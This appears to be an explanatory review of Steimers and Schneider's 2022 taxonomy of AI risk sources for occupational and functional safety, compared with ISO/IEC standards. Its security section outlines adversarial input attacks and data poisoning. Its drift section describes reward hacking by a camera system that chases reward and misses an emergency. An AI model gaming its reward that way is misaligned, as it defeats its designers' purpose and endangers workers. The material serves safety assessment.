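# Steimers and Schneider's 2022 Taxonomy of Sources of Risk in AI Systems

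## The 2022 paper and the safety engineering it builds on

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* is a paper by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider on how to assess the risk of a product that relies on artificial intelligence. It appeared in the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* in March 2022. The main part of the paper is a taxonomy of eight properties of an AI system that can lead to harm. Steimers and Schneider place this taxonomy within a risk management process adapted from standards for machinery and medical devices.

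Steimers and Schneider both worked at IFA, the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of the German statutory accident insurers. Schneider heads IFA's Competence Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Big Data. Steimers was also a professor at Koblenz University of Applied Sciences by October 2022, when he presented the taxonomy in a conference talk, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

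Accident insurance is compulsory in Germany, and the umbrella association DGUV counts over 70 million insured people. In *Statutory accident insurance*, the German labour ministry (BMAS) lists prevention first among the insurers' duties, ahead of rehabilitation and compensation. Employers alone finance the scheme in the commercial sector, and their contributions depend partly on how hazardous the work is. The insurers that pay for accidents therefore also have a legal duty to prevent them, and IFA does much of their technical work. In 2024, IFA spent 38% of its working capacity on research and development, 33% on consultancy and 12% on testing and certification. Its director, Rolf Ellegast, said in *Three questions for Professor Dr Rolf Ellegast* (2025) that around 50 of its experts sat on 109 standards committees in 2024. This helps explain why Steimers and Schneider wrote their paper partly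 as input for future standards.

AI concerns the insurers because manufacturers are building it into protective devices, which stop a machine before it injures someone, and into assistance systems that recognise a dangerous situation and warn of it. These products could prevent accidents that older technology cannot, but they can also fail in unfamiliar ways. DGUV points out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that machines using AI change the physical and mental stress on the people who work with them.

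Steimers first addressed the subject with his IFA colleague Thomas Bömer. In *Sources of Risk and Design Principles of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they argued that AI brings its own sources of risk and that a risk assessment should examine them early. Steimers and Schneider found that paper incomplete because it left out security, offered neither a full taxonomy nor a structured process for a whole risk assessment, and described each source too briefly for a reader to understand the difficulty.

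### Risk, functional safety and integrity levels

The word "risk" has two technical meanings. In ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, it means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Safety engineers use the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Steimers and Schneider adopt the narrower definition because occupational safety already uses it. A source of risk is then a property of a system or of its use that can lead to harm.

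Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system doing its job correctly. A guard rail protects people by being there. A light barrier protects them only if its sensor notices the interrupted beam, its electronics send the stop signal and the motor actually stops. The main standards for systems of this second kind are the IEC 61508 series. They grade the required reliability of each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduces the failure bands:

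| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand, for functions needed at most about once a year | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers first estimate how bad the consequences would be if the function failed. That estimate determines the safety integrity level (SIL), which limits the development and testing measures they may choose from.

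Machine learning fits this scheme badly. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, put the typical error rate of learned classifiers at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. SIL 4 requires one in ten thousand or better. The gap is wider for the hourly limits. A camera system that checks one picture a second and errs on one in a thousand makes three or four errors an hour, whereas SIL 1, the most lenient grade, allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Not every error is dangerous, and a system can compare several pictures before it acts, but the gap to close is very large.

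Adler and Klaes themselves note, however, that IEC 61508 applies these probabilities only to random hardware faults. It treats every software fault as systematic, meaning that someone introduced it and careful development should prevent it. A learned model fits neither category well. The same picture will normally produce the same wrong answer every time, as with a software bug, yet the model will still make errors at some rate even if its developers made no identifiable mistake. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose treating these errors as random failures and counting them toward the failure rate allowed by the relevant SIL. That seems the more honest approach, though it requires a trustworthy estimate of the error rate. Operating experience will rarely provide one for SIL 4, the highest level, because by their calculation this would take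 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine.

Learned models are also harder to test than ordinary software. Steimers and Schneider's example is boundary value analysis, a standard way to check ordinary software. Suppose a program stops a machine whenever someone comes within 50 centimetres. The programmer wrote that threshold, and the program follows the same instructions for every distance below it. A tester can therefore learn most of what matters by trying 49, 50 and 51 centimetres and the two ends of the sensor's range. This is much harder if the program instead uses a camera and a model that has learned from example pictures to recognise people. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number about 24,000 digits long. The model divides these pictures into "person" and "no person", but nobody wrote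 down the boundary, so the tester does not know where to look for it. A right answer on one picture also guarantees little about a slightly different one. Steimers and Schneider add that learned models can carry biases specific to AI, which the checks in existing software safety standards do not cover.

When Steimers and Schneider wrote, no standard filled this gap. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety and standardisation, Steimers and Bömer judged that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on the subject. They had hopes for a technical report then in draft, ISO/IEC TR 5469, but also some criticisms of it. The report came out in 2024, and DIN published the German edition, *Artificial intelligence*, in 2025. A follow-up technical specification, TS 22440, was still in committee in October 2025,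 according to a mailing-list post headed *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*.

### The proposed process

Steimers and Schneider built their five-step process from two older standards. ISO 12100, for machinery, was the natural starting point for occupational safety. Under this standard, the engineer determines the machine's limits, identifies its hazards, and then reduces the risk. But Steimers and Schneider thought it needed changes for systems that perform complex tasks in complex surroundings, and they found a precedent in ISO 14971, for medical devices. An active medical device interacts with the human body, and no manufacturer can test it against every state the body might be in. Device makers therefore add field studies to their other tests and monitor the product after it goes on sale so that they can correct or recall it. Steimers and Schneider assume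 that an AI system relates to its environment roughly as such a device relates to the body.

1. **Definition of risk acceptance criteria.** The first task is to settle how much risk may remain. The authors list six factors that bear on this: the extent of the damage, the benefit, whether people take the risk voluntarily, the costs, secondary effects, and how long the damage takes to appear. They regard the answer as largely a tacit social consensus, and they cite German nuclear power, where accidents changed public opinion and policy soon followed. For AI they saw few settled social positions. They also propose no threshold of their own, so a company that follows the process must find one elsewhere.

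2. **Risk assessment.** Assessors define the purpose of the system and its limits, then search for hazards. They can use fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the faults that could combine to cause it, or failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each component's failure to its consequences. The eight sources of risk enter here, as things to look for. For each risk the assessors then estimate the severity of the harm and its probability. Probability in turn depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether they could still avoid or limit the harm. Steimers and Schneider concede that the opening task is hard for AI, since often nobody can fully define the boundaries of the environment.

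3. **Risk evaluation.** The assessors compare the estimated risk with what is tolerable. A third party often takes part, to give a neutral opinion.

4. **Risk control.** If the risk is too high, engineers choose and carry out measures against it and assess what remains. They must also check whether the measures create new risks, weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, and decide whether the overall result is acceptable. If it is not, they go round again.

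5. **Market observation.** After the sale, the manufacturer collects incident reports, press coverage, specialist literature and, where possible, accident data. This is the step that ISO 14971 contributes most plainly.

Steimers and Schneider take their order of preference for risk control measures from Guide 51. Inherently safe design comes first. Engineers should turn to safeguards and protective devices only where that is impossible, and to information for users as a last resort. Adler and Klaes illustrate the same ranking with a machine that has no sharp edges and a weaker motor, then a light barrier that shuts the machine down, and finally a warning sign.

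They also explain why AI makes this ranking harder to follow. A collaborative robot, which works beside people without a fence, is inherently safer if its gripper can only move slowly and weakly, but then it does less work. A protective function that slows the gripper only when a person is near would preserve its output, but it has to perceive the person, which learned models are good at. This creates commercial pressure to use the second-ranked kind of measure instead of the first, which puts AI inside the safety function.

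### Safe design, margins and safe failure in a learned model

For the technical measures, Steimers and Schneider draw on earlier work applying safety engineering to machine learning. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, and then Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, examined what four general safety strategies could mean for a model that learns from data: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Steimers and Schneider keep the first three and replace the fourth with "safety-related protective measures", a broad category that ranges from external protective devices to the controlled software development of IEC 61508.

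Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. Varshney and Alemzadeh's example is an airship without hydrogen. In a model, the equivalent hazard is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without causing it. Engineers can find and delete such a feature if the model is simple enough for a person to read. Steimers and Schneider accept that simple models are often less accurate. Varshney and Alemzadeh take a stricter view of explanations and do not count a complex model as inherently safe if its explanation is added afterwards, because that explanation is not the rule by which the model decides.

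Safety margins take more translating. If a hook breaks at ten tonnes and its designers allow loads of two, the safety factor is five and the safety margin eight tonnes. A model has no breaking load. What it has is uncertainty about whether working conditions will match the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh write $\theta$ for this unknown, $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss of a model $h$ under it, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the loss of the best model that someone who knew $\theta$ could have built. Developers then look for the $h$ that minimises

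$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr) \quad\text{or}\quad \max_{\theta}\,\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}.$$

The difference corresponds to a margin and the ratio to a factor. With either one, the developers prepare for the worst case instead of the average one, but only among the conditions they thought to include in $\theta$. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni et al., 2019) uses "margin" differently again, for the gap between a model's performance in training and in the open world, so a smaller margin is safer, unlike in the hook example.

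Steimers and Schneider's own version is more practical. They want a zone that separates reliable decisions from uncertain ones, so they prefer models that calculate how uncertain each prediction is. For a classifier, one possible measure is distance from the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible inputs where the predicted class changes. This makes sense where training examples are plentiful. The boundary there runs through the region where the two classes overlap, so cases near it are ambiguous and cases far from it are clear.

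Steimers and Schneider agree with Varshney and Alemzadeh that where training examples are sparse, an object's distance from the decision boundary carries no information about how reliable its classification is. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell people from pallets by height and width, using objects up to two metres tall. Its boundary extends beyond two metres in a direction that depends on the type of model (a straight line continues straight), not on any data from that region. An object four metres tall may therefore land far from the boundary and receive a confident label, although the training data included nothing like it. Specialists call the model's built-in assumptions inductive bias. Steimers and Schneider write "inductive errors", which is probably a slip.

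This also matters for safe failure, the principle behind electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train. Its counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, where the model gives no answer when its uncertainty is high and passes the case to a person. Steimers and Schneider note that a collaborative robot would first have to bring its arm into a safe state. Since the reject option also relies on a measure of uncertainty, a poor measure will keep it from triggering on the strange inputs it was installed to catch. Varshney and Alemzadeh would therefore send every rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence. They admit that this takes time. When decisions must be made in milliseconds, the only option is to stop the operation in a reasonable manner.

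All these measures presuppose that the assessors know what to look for. Steimers and Schneider sort their eight sources of risk into two groups:

- **Ethical aspects:** fairness; privacy; degree of automation and control.
- **Reliability and robustness:** complexity of the intended task and usage environment; degree of transparency and explainability; security; system hardware; technological maturity.

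## The eight sources of risk

Steimers and Schneider offer a scale for rating a system on each of four sources (automation, transparency, hardware and maturity). For the other four, they offer metrics, legal principles or countermeasures instead. Only the hardware scale connects directly to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

### Fairness and privacy

Steimers and Schneider define fairness as treating the same facts equally for every person unless an objective reason justifies a difference. A later standard, ISO/IEC 23894, classes fairness as something to protect rather than a source of risk. A model can become unfair because its training data contain too few examples from one group or record the decisions of prejudiced people. The assessor first asks whether the system's decisions affect anyone, and whether it has any information that distinguishes individuals or groups. If either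 answer is no, Steimers and Schneider assume that the risk is low. The second question is easy to get wrong because other features often reveal a protected attribute such as religion or disability, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A system can therefore discriminate by an attribute it never receives.

Developers can rebalance the data by changing labels, reweighting examples or resampling them. To check the result, Steimers and Schneider list nine fairness metrics, and their explanation of one of them, equalised odds, contains an error. They first state the condition correctly, then add that "intuitively" the number of people classified as positive should be the same in both groups. The definition from Hardt and colleagues does not imply that. Let $\hat Y$ be the system's decision, $Y$ the truth and $A$ the group:

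$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y\},\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

For $y=1$ this equates the true positive rates of the two groups, and for $y=0$ the false positive rates. Suppose a system selects qualified applicants from two groups of 100 people, with 50 qualified people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups it accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified, so equalised odds holds exactly. It then selects

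$$0.8\times 50+0.1\times 50=45 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times 20+0.1\times 80=24$$

people. Equal numbers would instead be statistical parity, which is a separate entry in the same list. Hardt and colleagues reject parity as a measure of fairness, partly because it would forbid even a perfect system, which here would select 50 and 20. An assessor who relied on the gloss would fail a system that meets the condition.

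On privacy, Steimers and Schneider warn that an attacker may be able to extract personal training data from a finished model, and that a system combining previously separate data can identify people whom the data do not name. Their remedies include anonymising, perturbing or aggregating the data and collecting only what the purpose requires. They also suggest federated learning, in which several computers each train a model on their own data and developers then merge the models. The raw data stay where they are, but someone could still try to extract them from the merged model.

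### Degree of automation and control

The third source is the extent to which a system works without human supervision and control. As that extent grows, the operator has less information about what the system is doing and fewer ways to intervene, so unexpected behaviour becomes harder to notice and correct. Steimers and Schneider take their scale from the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989:

| Level | What the system does |
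|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing on its own; the operator controls it fully |
| Assistance | Helps an operator |
| Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions by itself while an external agent keeps control |
| Conditional automation | Performs a specific task continuously while an external agent stands ready to take over |
| High automation | Carries out parts of its mission without outside intervention |
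| Full automation | Carries out its whole mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomy | Can change its goals or area of operation without outside intervention, control or oversight |

Steimers and Schneider number these seven levels from 0 to 7, which would make eight. They also place full automation at level 6, which is correct only if the count starts at 1. The zero may come from the scale for cars in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which has six levels numbered from 0 to 5. The names are safer to use than the numbers. The same seven levels appear without numbers in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469.

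How dangerous a system is depends on its level of automation and, to a large extent, on whether it has a critic, Steimers and Schneider's term for a person or technical device that checks or approves its decisions. A technical critic can be a second, independent safety device, like the redundant components that functional safety engineers already use. A human critic can step in during an emergency or confirm each decision before the system acts on it.

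Adding a person does not automatically lower the risk, because people react slowly and may misread the situation. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the example of an automated car that is driving very cautiously because there is black ice on the road. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand the caution and takes over. Steimers and Schneider also want human action always to take precedence over the system's, but in this case their rule would give control to the driver, who is unaware of the ice. As one partial remedy, TR 5469 describes a simulation that shows the supervisor (its term for the critic) the likely outcome of each decision before they make it, but a driver may not have time for this.

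Assessors also have to consider whether the system can change itself. A system with continuous learning keeps training while it is in use. This lets it adapt to new conditions, but it can also drift from its specification, so a test done before the sale is weak evidence of how it will behave a year later.

### Whether any present system is autonomous

Steimers and Schneider argue that no system had reached the top level, autonomy, when they wrote in 2022. They call a system autonomous if it governs itself by its own rules and nobody outside controls or oversees it. A heteronomous system follows rules that people have defined or validated, or remains open to outside control. In their view, machine learning systems are not autonomous, because people chose the learning algorithm, the training data and the task, and so retained full supervision throughout. People often assume otherwise because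 these systems work out their own rules from data.

Steimers and Schneider also draw on Kant, who understood autonomy as the capacity to act by objective morality instead of desire. This ties autonomy to free will, which they hold a deterministic machine does not have. They also cite *Moral Machines*, in which Wallach and Allen distinguish three degrees of moral capacity. In a system with operational morality, the designers have settled the moral significance of everything it does. A system with functional morality can make moral judgements without direct instruction, and a full moral agent can form its own principles. Steimers and Schneider place the AI of their day at the lowest degree, operational morality.

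The philosophical argument requires more for autonomy than the scale does. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the published version of ISO/IEC 22989, defines autonomy as the ability to modify one's "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. This definition does not require free will, consciousness or morality, so a deterministic program that rewrote its own goals while nobody could stop it would qualify.

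The argument from human design is more relevant, but it concerns how a system began. People can choose the first goal and the training data and still lose the ability to control what the system does later. The claim of full supervision is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of reward hacking, described below, where a system satisfies its reward in a way its designers did not foresee. Deciding whether a system belongs at the top level therefore requires checking, for each system, whether it can change its goals or its area of operation and whether anyone could prevent it.

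### Complexity of the task and environment

This source is the range of situations that a system must handle in its intended use. If the range is very large, nobody can describe it completely, so the specification stays vague and the system will eventually face situations its developers never considered. Machine learning makes this worse because the training data take the place of a written specification. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a system that finds people in photos on social networks. In a factory, it may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment because nobody in its training photos wore any.

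A vague specification also undermines the safety case. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the meaning of "safety function" depends on the specification, so a vague one makes even the tolerable level of safety uncertain.

Steimers and Schneider regard complexity as the origin of problems that other researchers list separately, including incomplete specifications and models too complicated to explain. They give no scale for measuring complexity. They offer assessors questions about the input (is it static or changing, discrete or continuous?) and fourteen characteristics of good data, such as accuracy, representativeness and timeliness, but no thresholds for those characteristics. Their most useful advice is to ask first whether the safety function needs machine learning at all and, if it does, to look for a simpler requirement that serves the same purpose.

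Steimers and Schneider give the example of a collaborative robot arm that must not reach for a person. To follow this rule directly, the system must recognise people, who vary widely in shape, posture and clothing. The authors instead propose letting the arm grip only certain known workpieces. In their view, this still fulfils the original goal, and workpieces are far easier to recognise because engineers can specify them completely.

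The new rule is an improvement for gripping, mainly because the system no longer grips unfamiliar things by default. Suppose a worker in an unfamiliar protective suit stands within reach. Under the old rule, a system that does not recognise the worker as a person may treat them as something to pick up. Under the new rule, the arm leaves them alone because they do not match any known workpiece. The system can still mistake a glove for a part, since it must now reject everything that is not a workpiece, including every possible view of a person.

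However, the rule doesn't restrict the arm's path. If a worker leans across the table while the arm is swinging towards a valid workpiece, or is holding that workpiece, the arm can hit them without breaking the rule. Steimers and Schneider's claim is literally correct because the original wording only covers reaching for a person, but such a requirement is meant to keep the arm from injuring people. To prevent injuries, the robot still needs limits on speed and force, a barrier, or some way to detect people near its path. Detecting people brings back the recognition problem that the new rule was supposed to avoid.

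### Drift and learning by reward

Even a good specification can go out of date. Steimers and Schneider distinguish two ways in which this happens. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the correct answer. Their joint distribution is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

In data drift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, for example when a new season brings different light or a technician replaces a sensor with one that has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the relationship $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input now has a different correct output. Steimers and Schneider describe this as a change in the relationship between the input and the model's output, but a fixed model still gives the same output for the same input.

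Steimers and Schneider illustrate concept drift with a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close a worker may come to a machine. The drift occurs when someone increases the machine's speed. Suppose the machine needs half a second to stop. If its speed rises from half a metre per second to one metre per second, the distance it can travel before stopping rises from at most 25 centimetres to at most 50. A worker 40 centimetres away is then no longer safe, although the sensor reading is the same.

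The usual remedy is to detect the drift, then select or reweight training examples and retrain. Data drift is much easier to detect because the inputs look different. In the example of the faster machine, the inputs look the same as before, so software that monitors only the inputs will not detect the drift. Somebody has to report the change of speed, or the system needs feedback on whether its answers were right. Retraining also adds work, because engineers must validate the new model.

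Two further problems arise in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. One is reward hacking, in which the system collects the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Steimers and Schneider imagine a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people. It learns to follow whoever is in view, because this yields steady detections, and misses an emergency elsewhere. They suggest having a second, independent system verify the reward claims, or training the reward function beforehand so that the first system cannot influence it.

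The other problem is unsafe exploration. A learning system has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them may be dangerous. A driverless transport vehicle is the obvious example, but software that controls an industrial process can do as much harm if it experiments on the real plant instead of a simulation.

Here Steimers and Schneider give priority to a supervisory function that takes over when it detects danger. They also propose building safety into the reward, for instance by scoring a vehicle on both short routes and distance from people. The vehicle can then accept less safety in exchange for a shorter route. Suppose the reward is $-L+\lambda s$, where $L$ is the length of the route in metres, $s$ is the closest distance to a person in metres and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. One route is 20 metres long and passes half a metre from a worker, and another is 30 metres long and stays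 3 metres away. With $\lambda=2$ the scores are −19 and −24, so the vehicle takes the close route. With $\lambda=5$ they are −17.5 and −15, so it takes the detour. Because the behaviour depends on the value someone guesses for $\lambda$, the reward can support the supervisory function but should not replace it.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency is the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about a system. Explainability is the system's ability to express, in terms people understand, the main factors behind its results. A company could make a neural network highly transparent by publishing all its parameters and training data, even if no one could explain any of its decisions. Some explanation is also possible without transparency. Steimers and Schneider mention RISE, a technique that gives some insight into what influences an image classifier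 without access to its internal workings.

Poor transparency leads to harm because developers and certifiers cannot find hidden faults, and users who do not know a system's limits may rely on it beyond them. Steimers and Schneider therefore match information to its readers. An auditor needs everything, from design decisions to how the developers collected the data, while a user mainly needs to know the system's purpose and known limits. Too much information confuses people. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that disclosure can conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets.

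The scale has four grades:

- **Explainable:** the system gives clear and coherent explanations.
- **Articulable:** it can extract the most relevant features and roughly show how they interact.
- **Comprehensible:** it cannot explain itself in real time, but people can check its behaviour against facts.
- **Black box:** no information is available about how it works.

This ladder combines properties that Steimers and Schneider have just separated, because the bottom grade is about missing information and the top one is about explanations. The fully published but unintelligible network has no obvious place on it. The top grade also requires only that explanations be clear and coherent, although Steimers and Schneider warn that such explanations can be inaccurate or incomplete. An assessor should therefore check accuracy separately. They add that explainability may not be a prime concern for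 functional safety, but still recommend a documented evaluation because it helps investigators after a failure.

### Security

AI systems need ordinary IT security, for which standards exist, but learned models have additional weaknesses. An attacker can poison a model's training data or alter the inputs of the finished model. Tiny changes to a picture, usually invisible to people, can produce a completely different answer. The attacker uses optimisation to find the small change that most disturbs the output. Such changes often work on several models. Since many products build on well-known models that anyone can download, an attacker can work out the changes on a public model and then use them elsewhere.

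An attacker who can't edit the images from a system's camera can still fool the system by altering the objects in front of it. Steimers and Schneider cite work by Eykholt and colleagues, who caused a classifier to misread traffic signs by putting stickers on them. Steimers and Schneider also say that hardware faults or noise could shift a model's output in a similar way without any attacker, so they want safety engineers to treat the weakness as a source of both random and systematic failures.

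The first defence Steimers and Schneider describe is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. Other methods try to clean the input before it reaches the model, or change it at random, for example by resizing or compressing the picture, so that a finely tuned disturbance no longer works. Steimers and Schneider report that both cleaning and random changes can fail. An attacker can overcome random changes with a technique called Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the disturbance for its average effect over many possible changes instead of for one exact picture. The paper recommends testing defences that use random changes against this technique. It offers much less against poisoned data, because all the specialised defences it lists deal with altered inputs.

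### System hardware

A model is only as dependable as the machine that runs it. Steimers and Schneider divide hardware failures into three groups:

- **Random failures** include short circuits, drifting clocks and soft errors, in which radiation or electrical noise flips a stored bit.
- **Common cause failures** occur when a single influence, such as heat or electromagnetic interference, disables several components together. They matter because they can defeat a backup.
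- **Systematic failures** come from mistakes in design or implementation.

These hardware faults also occur in ordinary computers, but AI changes how likely they are to cause a failure. A model moves far more data and does far more arithmetic than conventional software, which gives a fault more opportunities to cause one. Many models also run on graphics processors, whose memory is harder to monitor for faults. However, the paper cites reports that a model's internal redundancy can absorb some soft errors, though nobody can reliably predict how many.

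Training and operation usually take place on different machines, and both need examination. Developers typically train a model on powerful computers with software written in Python, then transfer the finished parameters to a small controller programmed in C or C++. Incompatibilities between the two systems, such as in memory management, can introduce errors. A flipped bit in one robot's controller affects only that robot, but a bit flipped during training may end up in the stored parameters and then in every robot sold. The random fault would then behave as a systematic one, by the definition that the Bureau of Indian Standards text takes from IEC 61508, because only a change to the product would remove it.

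Steimers and Schneider grade hardware from equipment capable of SIL 4 down through SIL 3, 2 and 1. The next grade is hardware without quantified failure rates that has proved itself in its field of application, and the lowest is unquantified hardware that has only recently appeared. Their list has seven entries but only six grades because the "proven" grade appears twice. The grades apply only to the hardware, so a model that misclassifies one picture in a thousand will do so just as often on a processor fit for SIL 4.

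### Technological maturity

The last source is how well developed and free of errors a technology is in a particular application. New technology carries undiscovered risks and lacks the record that assessors can study for an established one. Steimers and Schneider suggest counting the hours of operation in a similar setting and examining the incidents reported in that time. They also sort technologies into six categories: current, preferred, limited, strategic, emerging and out of service. The operating record is a better guide to safety, because the categories describe how widely industry uses a technology more than how safe it is, and "current" and "preferred" overlap. The record is much less useful if the manufacturer retrains the model or moves it to a new workplace.

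People who have worked beside a machine for years without an accident tend to become less alert to its risks, so Steimers and Schneider treat maturity as a benefit only if monitoring and maintenance continue.

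## Evidence from documents: literature, standards and later catalogues

Steimers and Schneider found seven of their eight sources of risk by reading, and added the eighth, hardware, only after comparing the list with fatal accidents. They began with the problems that machine learning researchers discussed most. They took explainability from the large literature on explainable AI. They traced the lack of explainability to the complexity of the models, and that to the complexity of the tasks and environments in which people use them, which became another source. They drew the degree of automation from debates about how much of a task to automate, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to refuse certain fully automated decisions. Privacy came from machine learning's need for large data sets, security from research on attacks, fairness from research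 on biased decisions, and technological maturity from the general lack of experience with new techniques.

Steimers and Schneider then checked their list against Houben and colleagues' survey of measures for making AI systems safe. For each measure, they identified the problem it addresses and looked for that problem in their list. This is a sensible test, since engineers rarely develop remedies for problems that don't exist, but it cannot reveal a problem that nobody has yet tried to fix.

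Steimers and Schneider next checked their list of technical risk sources against a comparison by Mock and colleagues, which covered the requirements in the EU's draft AI regulation, in work by ISO/IEC and in the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. They added the then-current work of working group 3 of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. They concluded that their list was complete when measured against these documents, although the documents partly differed in terminology and content.

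The accident comparison, which came after this verdict, showed that hardware was missing. The document check might have found this gap earlier, because the paper cites drafts of several SC 42 documents, and two of them, ISO/IEC 23894 and TR 5469, have a heading for hardware in their published form. Either the drafts lacked that heading or the check missed it. A table matching each requirement to a source would show which, but the paper doesn't include one.

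The paper also gives no search terms, no databases, no count of works read or rejected, and no rule for deciding when two entries mean the same thing. Its bibliography of more than 150 items shows wide reading but not how Steimers and Schneider made their selection. They drew up the list and validated it themselves. Another team could follow the same method and arrive at six sources of risk or twelve, and nobody could tell where the two teams' decisions had differed.

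### Why the list has two groups and no entry for safety

The expert group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Steimers and Schneider base their two groups of risk sources on "ethical" and "robust". They leave out "lawful" because they want only technical sources, or sources that call for a technical solution. This excludes legal risks such as liability, though the GDPR still shapes their treatment of privacy.

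Several of the documents Steimers and Schneider compared list "safety" as a separate item. Their taxonomy leaves it out because they regard safety as the result of a reliable and robust system, which in turn results from more specific properties. This is a good reason, since an entry that amounts to "the system is unsafe" adds little to a checklist for finding causes of harm.

Steimers and Schneider are less sure where fairness belongs, and admit that measures to make a system fairer also make it more robust. They keep it in the ethical group because they see it as mainly an ethical matter during risk assessment and think only its countermeasures overlap with those for complexity.

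Placing automation in the first group is harder to defend. Steimers and Schneider describe only the second group as directly influencing safety, yet they also warn that highly automated systems can endanger reliability and safety. An engineer who therefore used only the second group for a safety assessment would not consider whether anyone can stop the machine.

### The list beside two international standards

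ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is a guide for organisations on managing AI risk. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, the standard has eleven objectives (things to protect) and seven sources of risk. TR 5469 covers AI in and around safety functions, and its clause 8 describes properties of AI systems and related risk factors.

| Steimers and Schneider | ISO/IEC 23894, Annex B (sources of risk) | ISO/IEC TR 5469, clause 8 |
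|---|---|---|
| Fairness | None; an objective in Annex A | No heading |
| Privacy | None; an objective in Annex A | No heading |
| Degree of automation and control | Level of automation | Level of automation and control |
| Complexity of the intended task and usage environment | Complexity of environment | Issues related to environments |
| Degree of transparency and explainability | Lack of transparency and explainability; also an objective | Degree of transparency and explainability |
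| Security | None; an objective in Annex A | Resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs |
| System hardware | System hardware issues | AI hardware issues |
| Technological maturity | Technology readiness | Maturity of the technology |
| Data quality, treated under complexity | Risk sources related to machine learning | No separate heading |
| No counterpart | System life cycle issues | No heading |

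Five of the eight sources of risk recur in Annex B and six in TR 5469. This overlap is weak confirmation of the taxonomy, because Steimers and Schneider used the committee's work to check their list. The committee's documents also depend on each other. AI Standards Hub's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Risk management* (2022) lists TR 5469 among the references of the draft of ISO/IEC 23894. Clause 8 of TR 5469 is also a literature review that cites many of the same papers.

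Some passages of TR 5469 and the paper are nearly identical. Both contain the camera system that follows people around to collect its reward, the machine that someone speeds up without updating the model, and the replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. Steimers and Schneider cite a 2020 draft of the report, but the research papers in the report's bibliography do not include theirs. It is unclear from the dates who drew on whom. The same is true of ISO/IEC 23894, because the journal received the paper on 19 January 2022 and BSI published the British edition of the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 23894. Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Risk management* (2022), two days later. The three texts are so closely related that their agreement should count as roughly one opinion.

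Unlike the paper, Annex B has a heading for problems of the system's life cycle. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, repeats both lists. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2023) edition gives design flaws, inadequate deployment, lack of maintenance and trouble with decommissioning as examples of these problems. The paper's eight sources mostly describe the system and its surroundings, so a careless installation has no obvious place among them, which seems a real gap for an accident insurer.

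Annex B also gives machine learning data its own heading, whereas Steimers and Schneider discuss data quality as a way of coping with complexity. Suppose a model only has to tell two known workpieces apart under constant light, but someone swapped the labels on half the training pictures. Because the task and environment are simple, an assessor working through the eight sources may pass quickly over complexity, the source that contains the questions about data.

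### Source of risk or objective

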